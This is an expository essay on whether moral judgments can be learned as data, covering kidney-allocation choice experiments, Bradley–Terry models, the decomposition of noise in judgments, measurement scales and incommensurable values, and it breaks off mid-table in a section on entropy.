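# Can moral judgments be learned as data? Regularity, noise and inconsistency in moral decision-making

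## What it means to treat moral judgments as data

Treating moral judgments as data means describing each situation as a list of numbers, recording how people judged it, and looking for a pattern that predicts how they would judge other situations. Psychologists and computer scientists have done this for self-driving car crashes, the rationing of medical care during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the allocation of donated kidneys. Whether the method can work depends on how regular the judgments are, whether a person judges the same situation the same way twice, and what it means when two people disagree.

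In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has 2 elderly dependents, has waited 5 years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has 1 elderly dependent, has waited 7 years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight.

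### A case as a row of numbers

Call anyone who gives a moral judgment a judge, in a courtroom or out of one, and call the situation put to the judge a case. Each property that describes the case is a feature. The judge's answer, once someone has written it down, is the label. The kidney case has five features for each patient:

| | Years gained | Elderly dependents | Years waiting | Work hours a week | Weight category |
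|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 25 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 (normal) |
| Patient B | 20 | 1 | 7 | 30 | 2 (overweight) |
| A minus B | 5 | 1 | −2 | −20 | −1 |

If a judge says that A should get the kidney, the case becomes the row (5, 1, −2, −20, −1) in the data, with the label A.

Whoever writes that row has already made some decisions. Four of the features come as numbers, but weight comes in six categories, from underweight to very morbidly obese. Numbering them 0 to 5, as in the table, treats every step as equally large and puts underweight at the opposite end from obesity, as if it were the healthiest category. Subtracting B from A loses something too: 25 years against 20 looks the same as 5 years against none, though a judge might feel quite differently about giving a kidney to someone who would gain nothing from it. (When Boerstler and colleagues added the original values to the differences,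 their model fitted the answers no better.)

Training is the search for a rule that turns the rows into the labels. For choices between two options researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each feature has a weight and the weighted differences add up to a score:

log (P(A) / P(B)) = w₁ × years gained + w₂ × dependents + w₃ × years waiting + w₄ × work hours + w₅ × weight category

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the judge picks A and B, and each feature is the difference between the two patients on that feature. A computer finds the weights that make the judge's recorded answers most probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that these weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.02 and −0.3. The score for the opening case is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 62 percent that this judge picks A.

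The same weights can be used to predict the judge's choice between a pair of patients the judge has never seen. If one patient would gain 10 more years, the other has waited 6 years longer, and they are otherwise alike, the score is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the prediction leans slightly towards the one who has waited longer. Researchers fit the weights in order to make such predictions about new cases. A participant who completed every session of the kidney study gave 600 answers, while Boerstler and colleagues count 5,760,000 possible comparisons. A rule that only reproduced the 600 answers would be no more useful than a list of them, so researchers usually hold some answers back from training and check the rule against those.

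A rule need not be a weighted sum. For comparison, Boerstler and colleagues also wrote down a policy that checks the features in a fixed order. The patient who has waited longer gets the kidney. If both have waited equally long, it goes to the one with more elderly dependents, and any remaining ties are decided by years gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. In the opening case, this policy gives the kidney to B at the first step, without considering A's extra years. Two judges can therefore apply definite rules to identical features and produce opposite labels.

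The list of features also limits what anyone can learn from the data. In the kidney study, the judges saw only the patients' listed features, but outside an experiment a doctor might also know that one patient has twice missed appointments. The doctor could then label two cases with identical rows differently and still be entirely consistent. Someone who sees only the rows and labels may be unable to tell whether the labels differ because a feature is missing or because the judge was inconsistent. Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction with the lens model, an account of how people judge from imperfect cues. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* explains that judgments miss the truth partly because the cues are only loosely connected with it, and partly because people use the cues inconsistently.

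### The next answer, the settled view and the right answer

Someone who fits a model to moral judgments may be trying to predict a judge's next answer, infer the view the judge really holds, or find the morally right answer. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

If a judge sees the kidney case ten times and picks A eight times, the best prediction of the next answer is A. It will be wrong about one time in five, and no method can do better unless the researcher has also recorded something that predicts the exceptions, such as the hour or the judge's mood. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach, given how often judges contradict themselves or one another.

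The settled view is what the judge would stand by without the influence of tiredness, haste or passing moods. If this judge's settled view is that A should get the kidney, the two answers for B are errors, and a model that always predicts A captures that view exactly but matches only 80 percent of the answers. Researchers can't observe a settled view directly. They can use the most frequent answer as a stand-in, but that assumes the judge has a settled view. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that equity between hospitals matters more than the number of patients treated and says the reverse the next day, though nothing relevant has changed. It is then unclear which policy the doctor prefers, if either. They also allow that a judge may be indifferent between two patients, and so might pick A on some days and B on others while still following one stable strategy.

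A further question is who ought to get the kidney. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the features included how many alcoholic drinks a day the patient had consumed before diagnosis and how many serious crimes the patient had committed. A judge who always passes over the heavier drinker is easy to predict and may hold the view firmly, but another thousand answers from that judge would not settle whether past drinking should count against a patient. Getting from people's judgments to the right answer requires a further premise, for instance that most people, or people who have thought carefully, tend to be right about such cases. That premise may be reasonable, but it does not come from the data.

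The proposal that raises these issues most directly comes from the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), they argue that an artificial moral agent should learn patterns from data on human conduct instead of following programmed rules. In their earlier *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), the data describe how people typically behave. The agent learns from them to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, and in a new situation it is supposed to predict behaviour that fits the examples. What people typically do is a weaker guide to what is right than what they say someone should do, which is what Boerstler and colleagues asked their participants. The empirical support is also thin so far. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) criticises the project for fragmentary results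 and for leaving out crucial details of the implementation. The proposal also requires human moral conduct to contain patterns regular enough for a learning program to find.

### Noise, bias, ambivalence and inconsistency

Moral judgments can be irregular in several ways, which affect a learner differently. One is noise, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines in *Noise* (2021) as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be the same. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who examines the same print twice, with no other information, and finds a match one time and an inconclusive result the other. If the analyst changes the verdict after hearing that the ballistics evidence suggests a different conclusion, Kahneman calls that bias.

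Bias is error that leans in one direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe a team at a shooting range whose shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, so an observer could predict where the next shot will go. A moral judge can likewise be predictable and wrong. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats the book's point for the courts that noise is proof of some error, but its absence does not prove accuracy.

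The same bias can look like a consistent preference or like inconsistency, depending on how a researcher collects the answers. Suppose a judge tends to favour whichever patient appears on the left of the screen. If patient A is always on the left, the judge favours A every time and seems consistent. Boerstler and colleagues switched the sides at random between presentations, which would make the same judge seem inconsistent.

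A judge is ambivalent when they feel pulled both ways within a single case. The opening case could easily cause this, since A would live longer and supports more people, while B has waited longer and could work more. An ambivalent judge may still choose A on all ten occasions, so that the labels don't reveal the conflict. Another judge may give varying answers out of boredom, without feeling any conflict.

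Judgments are inconsistent when they cannot all follow from one fixed view. Someone who prefers patient A to patient B, B to C, and C to A has no ranking of the three, even if they affirm each preference calmly and repeatedly. Someone is also inconsistent if they pick A when the description mentions the years a transplant would add, but B when it describes the same years as lost without one. The simplest inconsistency is giving two different answers to the identical case while holding the same view. If a judge hears a good argument and answers differently from then on, the answers come from two views, and it would be a mistake to call the change noise.

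### Splitting noise into parts

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe noise with two equations, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, restate for radiation oncologists:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The error equation can be applied to an example from Vasant Dhar's review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, in which two felons receive sentences of three and seven years when both should have received five. The errors are −2 and +2. Their average is zero, so there is no bias, and the whole mean squared error of 4 is noise. This calculation depends on knowing the correct sentence, but system noise can be calculated from the judgments alone, so a researcher can measure noise in moral matters without first settling what is right.

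Level noise is the difference between judges in average severity, and pattern noise is the difference in how they respond to particular cases beyond that average. Sunstein illustrates both in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), an interview about public administration. Judge Smith is strict in granting benefits or asylum and Judge Jones is lenient, which is level noise. Judge Williams is reluctant to give benefits for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and Judge Johnson is the other way round, which is pattern noise. Sunstein's last example is a judge who is strict when tired and lenient when energetic. This is occasion noise, the variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. It counts as part of pattern noise, and what remains once it has gone is stable pattern noise:

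pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Bias and level noise are easy to confuse. Dhar's example of bias is two judges who consider the same cases, one granting parole in 5 percent of them and the other in 95 percent, but by the book's definitions the difference between the judges is level noise.

A small table illustrates the parts with invented ratings. Two judges rate how wrong two acts are, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong), on a Monday and again that Friday. The first act is a daughter ending her dying father's life at his request, and the second is a cashier taking money from the till.

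| | Assisted death, Monday | Assisted death, Friday | Theft, Monday | Theft, Friday | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean of both | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

System noise is the spread of the ratings within each case. The four ratings of the assisted death lie 3, 5, 3 and 5 points from their mean of 5, and the squares of these distances average 17. The ratings of the theft all lie 1 point from their mean of 7, so the squared distances average 1. The average over the two cases is 9, and system noise is the square root of that, 3.

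The judges' own means, 8 and 4, each lie 2 points from the overall mean of 6, so squared level noise is 4. That leaves 5 for squared pattern noise, which divides into stable pattern noise and occasion noise. If the judges differed only in level, Judge 1, who rates 2 points above average, would average 7 for the assisted death and 9 for the theft. Judge 1's actual averages are 9 and 7. Each is off by 2 points, and Judge 2's are off by 2 in the opposite directions, so squared stable pattern noise is 4. Every rating lies 1 point from that judge's own average for that case, so squared occasion noise is 1. The three components add up to the total of 9.

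The difference between the two case means, 5 and 7, is not noise, because differences between cases are what a learner is supposed to pick up. A careless formula can still count them as noise. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, imagine annotators who agree perfectly that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. If pattern noise is measured by the spread of the case means, the result is about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the annotators never disagree.

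The second occasion matters just as much. A researcher who had only Monday's ratings would compute a squared pattern noise of 1, and one who had only Friday's would compute 9. Neither could tell how much of it would last until the next week. Most surveys that collect moral preferences for use in AI, according to Boerstler and colleagues, ask each question of each person once. (Even two occasions are few. A judge's average over two answers still contains some passing variation, and a real study would need more repeats, or a correction, to avoid overstating the stable part.)

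Level noise has no clear meaning in the kidney study because "Patient A" is only the label for whichever patient was shown on the left when the pair first appeared, and nobody can be strict or lenient towards a label. The other two kinds of noise, stable patterns and occasion noise, still apply.

### When the difference is one of values

Variation in judgments counts as noise only if it is unwanted. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that he has in mind mainly organisations that make decisions and want to speak with one voice. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing the same risk, but they differed by about 55 percent. This variation is unwanted because a customer's premium should not depend on which underwriter handles the file. But Kahneman also said that nobody wants all film reviewers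 to be identical.

People who answer a moral survey, unlike employees who are meant to be interchangeable, have not been asked to agree. The largest disagreement in the table is about the assisted death, which Judge 1 thinks gravely wrong and Judge 2 thinks hardly wrong at all, on both days. Most of this disagreement counts as level noise and stable pattern noise, but that doesn't show that either judge has made a mistake. They may weigh a person's wishes differently against the prohibition on killing, and each may have reasons they would still accept after long reflection.

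Dhar considers the reply that pattern noise is really the ability to fit a judgment to the specifics of a case, and answers that it still makes the outcome more uncertain. He is right about a defendant who will face one judge drawn by lot, and that uncertainty is arguably unfair whichever judge has the better values. The reply is stronger when the aim is to learn what people think about assisted death, because their disagreement is part of what there is to learn. Professional judges seem to take a similar view of their own variation. Kahneman told Nesterak that they treat their individual sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument. He also said that when the American sentencing guidelines stopped being mandatory in 2005, noise returned roughly to its earlier level and the judges were happier.

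Lasting differences between judges don't always reflect different values, though. Judge 1 may use the top of the scale more often than Judge 2 while thinking much the same about theft. Two judges may disagree about the kidney because one of them believes, rightly or wrongly, that transplants fail more often in obese patients, which is a medical disagreement that evidence could resolve. Occasion noise is the variation least likely to reflect values, since few people would defend a verdict that depended on how they had slept, but researchers still need to separate it from indifference and honest changes of mind.

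These distinctions affect how a researcher should use the labels. Averaging a judge's answers over several days is a sensible way to reduce occasion noise. Averaging across judges who hold different values can produce a view that nobody holds, such as the mean rating of 5 for the assisted death, which is far from either judge's rating. A majority label can also hide disagreement. In one of the other kidney comparisons, the answers split 52.9 to 47.1 percent, but the average participant made the same choice 86.4 percent of the time, so most of the split must have come from disagreement between people. Labeling that case "A" would discard nearly half of the answers. The alternative is to fit a separate model for each judge, but this requires many more answers from each person and leaves open whose model should decide when only one patient can receive a kidney.

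Kejriwal and colleagues note that people score 90 percent or lower on one well-known test of social common sense, even though the official answers came from people in the first place. They argue that it is doubtful whether a typical person is "wrong" on the rest. If a single correct label is questionable for everyday common sense, it needs more defence for moral judgments, which are much more contentious.

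Several kinds of research bear on how much regularity a learner could find in moral judgments. Measurement theory sets conditions for representing judgments as numbers, and learning theory distinguishes random, trivial and ordered data. Philosophers dispute whether moral judgments follow a pattern even in principle. Experimenters have repeated the same question to measure occasion noise, changed its wording, order or form to see whether the answer changes, and tested whether one person's judgments are consistent with each other. Interviews, and questionnaires that let people say they are torn, can reveal ambivalence that a forced choice conceals. Researchers can directly measure how well judgments of new cases can be predicted by testing models trained on large collections of moral judgments. Studies of method compare ways of building such models when the labels are noisy.

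## When numbers can represent moral judgments

A computer will fit weights to any column of numbers, whatever they stand for. Measurement theory studies what people claim when they assign numbers to things that are not numbers. If a researcher gives theft a 4 and assault a 7, the researcher may be claiming only that assault is worse. In that case, a higher number means a worse act, but the difference of 3 may mean nothing.

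### Codes, orders and scales

The simplest use of a number is as a code for a label. A researcher who records 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "permissible" could just as well use 17 and 4, as long as each number always stands for the same label. Some moral views seem to support only this use of numbers. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which tell people to remember the Sabbath and not to covet, but don't assign a value to doing so or rank actions by how fully they comply.

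Other views have more structure. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when one doubts which moral theory is true, distinguish the stronger kinds of scale by what one can do to the numbers without changing what they mean:

| Kind of number | What it records | Harmless changes | Moral example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Which label applies | Any other set of distinct numbers | 1 for "wrong", 0 for "permissible" |
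| Ordinal scale | Which is greater | Anything that keeps the order | Assault is worse than a broken promise, which is worse than a white lie |
| Interval scale | How one difference compares with another | Multiplying by a positive number, then adding any number | The step from white lie to assault is ten times the step from white lie to broken promise |
| Ratio scale | How many times as great | Multiplying by a positive number | Ten deaths are twice as bad as five |

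Temperature in Fahrenheit is on an interval scale because its zero is arbitrary, so 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. Length is on a ratio scale because a length of zero means no length at all.

The kind of scale determines which calculations make sense. Suppose two judges rate the wrongness of two acts. Both give the first act a 5, while one gives the second act a 9 and the other gives it a 0. The first act has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. If the ratings record only an order, squaring them all loses nothing, because each judge still ranks the acts the same way. But the means become 25 and 40.5, so the second act now has the higher one. Averaging moral ratings therefore requires at least an interval scale, as does any calculation that splits noise into squared parts.

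Averaging across judges also requires their ratings to share a unit. Makins discusses the same problem for moral theories, using the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. Under an impartial theory, a gift to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 and a gift to the winner's family scores 10. Under a theory that stresses family obligations, the scores are 40 and 60. The winner gives the impartial theory a 40 percent chance of being right and the family theory a 60 percent chance, so the weighted averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But nothing in the family theory fixes its unit. Multiplying both its scores by 100 changes nothing the theory implies, yet the averages become 2,800 for the charity and 3,604 for the family, which reverses the ranking. A researcher who pools ratings from judges who use the numbers differently has the same problem.

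Some values may have no common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls values incommensurable when no scale with a unit measures both, as many philosophers think is true of human lives and money. People may still be able to compare such values, since one can rank a life above a piece of safety equipment without knowing by how much. The weighted sum in the kidney example requires more than a ranking. With the invented weights of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent, one dependent is worth exactly five years, whoever the patient is. A judge could have a definite ranking of patients and still reject any fixed equivalence between dependents and years.

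### Putting options on a line

Representing a ranking alone requires less demanding conditions. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) asks when one can give each option a number so that a judge ranks A above B exactly when A has the higher number. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two options, the judge ranks one above the other or holds them equal. It must also be transitive, meaning that a judge who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

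Completeness requires the judge to have a view on every pair of options, including pairs that nobody would normally compare. Fishburn points out that people may lack a preference because they find two options equally good, are unsure what they prefer, or find the options incomparable. Giving both options the same number is right only in the first case.

Transitivity has to hold for ties too, but preferences can violate this requirement. Fishburn imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the best sum to allocate to a project. This person prefers $955 to $950 but has no sure preference between either sum and $1,080. If having no preference meant that two sums were equally good, $955 and $950 would each be as good as $1,080, so they would be as good as each other. That contradicts the person's preference for $955. Judges could easily prefer one of two patients who differ by a month of expected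 life, yet have no sure preference between either of them and a third patient. Only experiments can establish how often people's judgments are transitive.

Completeness and transitivity are enough if the options are finite in number or can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Fishburn's proof assigns the numbers one at a time. The first option on the list gets 0. Each later option gets a higher number than any used so far if it ranks above all the earlier options, and a lower number if it ranks below them all. An option that falls between two earlier ones gets a fraction between their numbers, and one that ties with an earlier option shares its number. There is always another fraction between two different fractions, so a suitable number is always available. The kidney study had only finitely many possible patients, so numbers can represent any judge's complete and transitive ranking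 of them, however odd the ranking.

When options involve quantities that can vary continuously, such as time, risk or welfare, representing the judgments with numbers requires a further condition. The usual one is continuity, which means that if the judge ranks A above B, a small enough change to either option leaves that ranking in place. Fishburn's weaker substitute requires a list of reference options such that, whenever the judge ranks one unlisted option above another, some listed option lies between them. He concedes that this condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation. It is modeled on the real numbers, which can't all be listed, although a fraction lies between any two of them and the fractions can be listed.

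### Strict priority

A judge who never hesitates can still fail these further conditions. Suppose a judge always chooses the rescue plan with the lower risk of killing a bystander, however small the difference, and considers the number of people rescued only if the risks are equal. This ranking is complete and transitive, but giving each plan one real number cannot represent it. Such rankings are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, and the work of the economist Gérard Debreu made them a standard counterexample.

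Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*, which can be applied to the rescue plans. Suppose suitable numbers existed. At each level of risk, a plan that rescues two people would have a higher number than a plan that rescues one, leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different levels of risk could not overlap, because both plans with the lower risk must have higher numbers than both plans with the higher risk. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of risk would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the levels of risk cannot all have different fractions, and suitable numbers cannot exist.

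A single number per option can represent strict priority if the thing that takes priority comes in whole numbers. Chang describes an extreme form of deontology, the family of moral theories built around duties, in which a duty outweighs any amount of welfare. A judge who ranks options first by how few duties they break and then by welfare can score each option by compressing welfare, whatever its amount, into the range between 0 and 1 and subtracting the number of broken duties. An option that breaks one duty then scores between −1 and 0, below every option that breaks none. The scores preserve the judge's ranking, but the compression makes the differences between them meaningless.

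Recorded data are never continuous either, so a researcher can always find numbers that reproduce a strict priority, but the numbers may be peculiar. For example, a policy might give a kidney to whoever has waited longer and use the number of dependents only to break ties. If nobody has more than two dependents and the hospital records waiting time in whole years, a weight of 3 per year and 1 per dependent reproduces the policy. If the hospital records days, the weight on waiting time becomes 3 per day, or about 1,100 per year, and if it records hours, the weight rises above 26,000 per year. The policy is the same in each case, so the size of the weight depends more on how the hospital records time than on anyone's moral views.

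### Neither better, worse nor equal

Completeness fails if neither of two options is better than the other and they are not equally good. The main argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

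The argument also applies to allocating kidneys. Suppose a judge thinks that neither patient A nor patient B has the stronger claim. Patient A+ is like A but would gain one more month, and the judge agrees that A+ has a stronger claim than A. The judge may still think that neither A+ nor B has the stronger claim. No set of numbers fits these judgments, because equal numbers for A and B would put A+ above B, and unequal numbers would contradict the judge's view that neither A nor B has the stronger claim.

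Philosophers disagree about what explains such cases. Some think that one option really is better, or that the two are equal, and that the judge doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, blame vagueness. Just as some people are borderline cases of baldness, it may be indeterminate whether A's claim is stronger than B's. Chang argues instead that the options can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable alongside better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart with that of Michelangelo, and then with that of a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to this last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step between sculptors could not make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable to Michelangelo. Critics dispute that premise, but they have also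 produced many counterexamples to the principle behind Broome's argument against incommensurability, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

The explanation affects what a learner could recover. If the judge is merely ignorant, a complete ranking exists and more information might reveal it, but if the options are on a par, even a perfectly informed judge would not have one. A survey that offers only "A" and "B" will produce a label in either case, and the label won't show whether the judge had a preference.

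Weaker forms of representation work for some of these cases. Fishburn shows that, under certain conditions, one can give each option an interval of numbers so that the judge ranks one option above another exactly when its whole interval lies higher. If A runs from 0 to 1, A+ from 2 to 3 and B from 0.5 to 2.5, then A+ ranks above A while B overlaps both. But suppose B has a slightly improved version, B+, and the judge still can't rank B+ against A or A+ against B. Since the judge can't rank A+ above B, B's interval must reach at least the bottom of A+, which lies above all of A. B+ lies above all of B, so it must also lie above all of A. Intervals therefore can't represent these judgments, because they would require the judge to rank B+ above A.

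Fishburn's results still allow a one-way representation for such a judge, at least if the options are finite in number and the judge's strict preferences are transitive. Whenever the judge ranks one option above another, the preferred option has the higher number. But a higher number no longer guarantees that the judge ranks an option higher, so someone who sees only the numbers can't tell which differences reflect a preference.

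### Which properties matter, and how

A moral view can be precise without giving every option a number. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. They call this a reason-based representation because it includes the reasons for a verdict as well as the verdict.

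An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows how a simple rule can lead to choices that no fixed ranking can represent. At a dinner party, it is rude to take the biggest piece of cake. A guest who is offered a big, a medium and a small piece may take either of the smaller two, but if only the medium and small pieces are left, the guest should take the small one. A fixed ranking would have to place the medium piece both level with the small one and below it. The rule depends on whether a piece is the biggest on offer, which depends on the other pieces.

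In their notation, K is a context, N(x, K) is the set of properties of option x that matter in K, and S ⊵ T means that the set of properties S at least matches T. An option is permissible if it at least matches every available option:

x is permissible in K if N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every option y available in K.

For a utilitarian, the only property that matters is the total welfare an option produces, and more welfare outweighs less. For someone who forbids every violation of rights, an option is permissible only if it violates none. Dietrich and List prove that their scheme covers any theory that meets one condition. The theory must permit an option if its properties have been good enough, in one context or another, against those of each alternative now available.

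This is much less than a utility scale requires. The relation ⊵ does not measure how far one set outweighs another, and it need not be complete or even transitive. If no available option ranks at least as high as all the others, none is permissible, which is one way to represent a moral dilemma. Weighted sums are a special case in which each property has a number and the set with the larger total ranks higher. They fit only theories in which a property counts the same way whatever other properties accompany it.

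The scheme can also explain choices that seem circular. Dietrich and List consider someone who would rather save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment than cure one young person of a terminal illness, and would rather save several billion people from a very slight impairment than save the 10,000. Yet this person would cure the terminal illness rather than prevent the slight impairments. These choices make sense if helping the larger group always adds more to total welfare, and if it is disrespectful to let someone suffer a loss far greater than anyone would suffer under the alternative. Preventing the slight impairments is then disrespectful only when the dying person could have been cured instead. All three choices follow from a single transitive weighing that includes this property, but a researcher who left it out would call the person inconsistent.

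But if we can add properties freely, we can make any set of choices look consistent. The same problem arises in a long-running debate about whether every moral theory can be rewritten as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. The philosophers Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have suggested that at least every plausible theory can be, if the notion of an outcome is broad enough. In the cake example, we might count "having taken the biggest piece" as part of the outcome. Dietrich and List show that such a rewriting is always possible if we describe each option together with its whole context, so that no option ever occurs twice. We can then give every permitted option a value of 1 and every forbidden option a value of 0, and rewrite the theory as an instruction to maximise value.

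A good objection to this representation is that it is empty, since the values only repeat the verdicts. A value for "taking the medium piece at last Tuesday's dinner" doesn't help anyone predict what is permissible at the next dinner. Dietrich and List acknowledge that their own scheme can become empty in the same way. If "being option x in context K" may count as a relevant property, the scheme can represent any set of verdicts, so one must first decide which properties could plausibly matter. A researcher who chooses the features for a kidney study has to make that decision before collecting any labels.

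Even a sensible representation may not capture the judge's reasons. Two theories can permit exactly the same acts for different reasons. A model could therefore predict all of a judge's verdicts and still misrepresent why the judge gave them.

### From rankings to probabilities

Rankings describe a judge whose answers stay the same. If the answers vary, a researcher needs probabilities, such as those of the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney example. The weighted differences in that example add up to the difference between two scores, one for each patient, so with s(x) for the score of option x the model becomes

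log (P(A) / P(B)) = s(A) − s(B)

The logarithm is the natural one, and the left-hand side is known as the log-odds. Solving for the probability of A gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose A would gain 20 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 years and has one dependent, and they are otherwise alike. With weights of 0.1 per year and 0.5 per dependent, and leaving out the features they share, A scores 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 and B scores 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9. The difference is 1.1, and e to the power 1.1 is about 3, so the odds of choosing A are about 3 to 1. We would expect the judge to pick A about 75 percent of the time.

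A score of 3.0 means nothing by itself, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The difference between two scores has a definite meaning, but only in terms of odds. Doubling every score would raise a difference of 1.1 to 2.2 and the probability from 75 to 90 percent, whereas doubling the values on an ordinary interval scale wouldn't change what they represent.

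The model also makes predictions that go beyond transitivity. If a judge picks A over B 75 percent of the time, and B over C 75 percent of the time, the two differences of 1.1 add up, and the judge should pick A over C 90 percent of the time. Some predictions look doubtful. If A would gain one year more than B and they are otherwise identical, the difference is 0.1 and the predicted probability of choosing A is only 52.5 percent. Yet a judge who cares about years of life at all, and notices that nothing else differs, would presumably pick A almost every time. The model also cannot exactly match a judge who follows a strict rule without error, because it never gives a probability of 0 or 100 percent. A computer fitting the model to such a judge's choices would keep increasing the weights without limit.

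It is tempting to read a large difference in scores as a strong conviction, but choice frequencies can't establish that. To see why, write v(A) and v(B) for the strength of each patient's claim in the judge's own view, and σ for the amount of noise in the judge's answers:

log (P(A) / P(B)) = (v(A) − v(B)) / σ

One judge might see a difference of 2.2 between the patients and have a noise level of 2, while another sees a difference of 1.1 and has a noise level of 1. Both will pick A 75 percent of the time. Asking them the same question a thousand times would measure that percentage more precisely, but would not show which judge sees the larger difference or has less noise. When researchers pool answers from many people, the same figure could also mean that three-quarters of the judges always pick A and the rest always pick B.

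The fitted weights are the judge's own weights divided by σ, so if tiredness doubles the noise, they all halve, even though the judge cares about years and dependents as much as before. The ratios between the weights stay the same, so a dependent is still worth five years. Ratios are therefore safer than raw weights for comparing two judges, or one judge on two days.

Comparing differences within one judge's answers also requires assuming that the noise is the same for every case. If the judge answers more erratically about unfamiliar cases, the fitted scores will place the options in those cases closer together than the judge believes they are.

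## How random, trivial and ordered data differ

A computer can fit the Bradley–Terry model to answers that a judge chose by tossing a coin. It will still produce a weight for every feature, and if there are few enough cases, the weights may even reproduce every answer. Whether anyone can learn from a set of labels depends on what kind of data they are. Three strings of 20 digits illustrate the main kinds:

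| Kind | String |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 00000000000000000000 |
| Coin flips | 11010001110100101100 |
| A rule with exceptions | 01010111010101000101 |

Suppose 1 means "wrong" and 0 means "permissible", and a survey alternates between harmless acts and thefts. The first string could come from a judge who permits everything, and the second from one who decides by tossing a coin. The third could come from a judge who condemns only theft but made mistakes on the seventh and sixteenth cases.

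### The shortest description

In the 1960s, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. A program that prints a million zeros hardly needs to be longer than one that prints twenty. For a million digits that alternate with some exceptions, the program has to contain the alternating pattern and a list of the exceptions. For a million coin flips, the shortest program will almost certainly contain the flips more or less in full.

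Most strings of binary digits can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. Programs are also strings of binary digits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

No program can calculate this complexity for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion digits. The second program would be far shorter than a billion digits, yet it would print a string that no program of a billion digits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

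The length of any program that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity. A researcher can therefore show that data contain a pattern by finding one, but has no general way to show that they contain none. The digits of π, for example, pass the usual tests for randomness, although a short program can print them. An unsuccessful search for a pattern in someone's moral judgments is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

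Coin flips are the most complex of the three strings in Kolmogorov's sense, but studying the first half-million flips doesn't help anyone predict the next one. The whole description of the zeros applies to new digits, but there is almost nothing in it to learn. The description of the third string includes the alternation, which applies to new digits, and the list of exceptions, which doesn't.

### Labels and features together

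With moral judgments, the sequence of labels matters less than how the labels relate to the features. If a judge always favours the kidney patient with more years to gain, and a computer randomly decides which of the two patients to call A, the judge's labels will look like coin flips. But anyone who can see the features can reproduce every label with a one-line rule.

What counts is how much the features reduce uncertainty about the labels. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a share p of the labels are "A" and the rest are "B", the entropy per label, in bits, is

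H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An even split gives one bit per label, which is as uncertain as a coin flip. If 95 percent of the labels are alike, the entropy is only 0.286 bits, because the common answer is a safe guess. A researcher can compare this figure with the entropy that remains once the features are known:

| Kind of data | Bits for 1,000 labels without the features | Bits with the features |
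|---|---|---|
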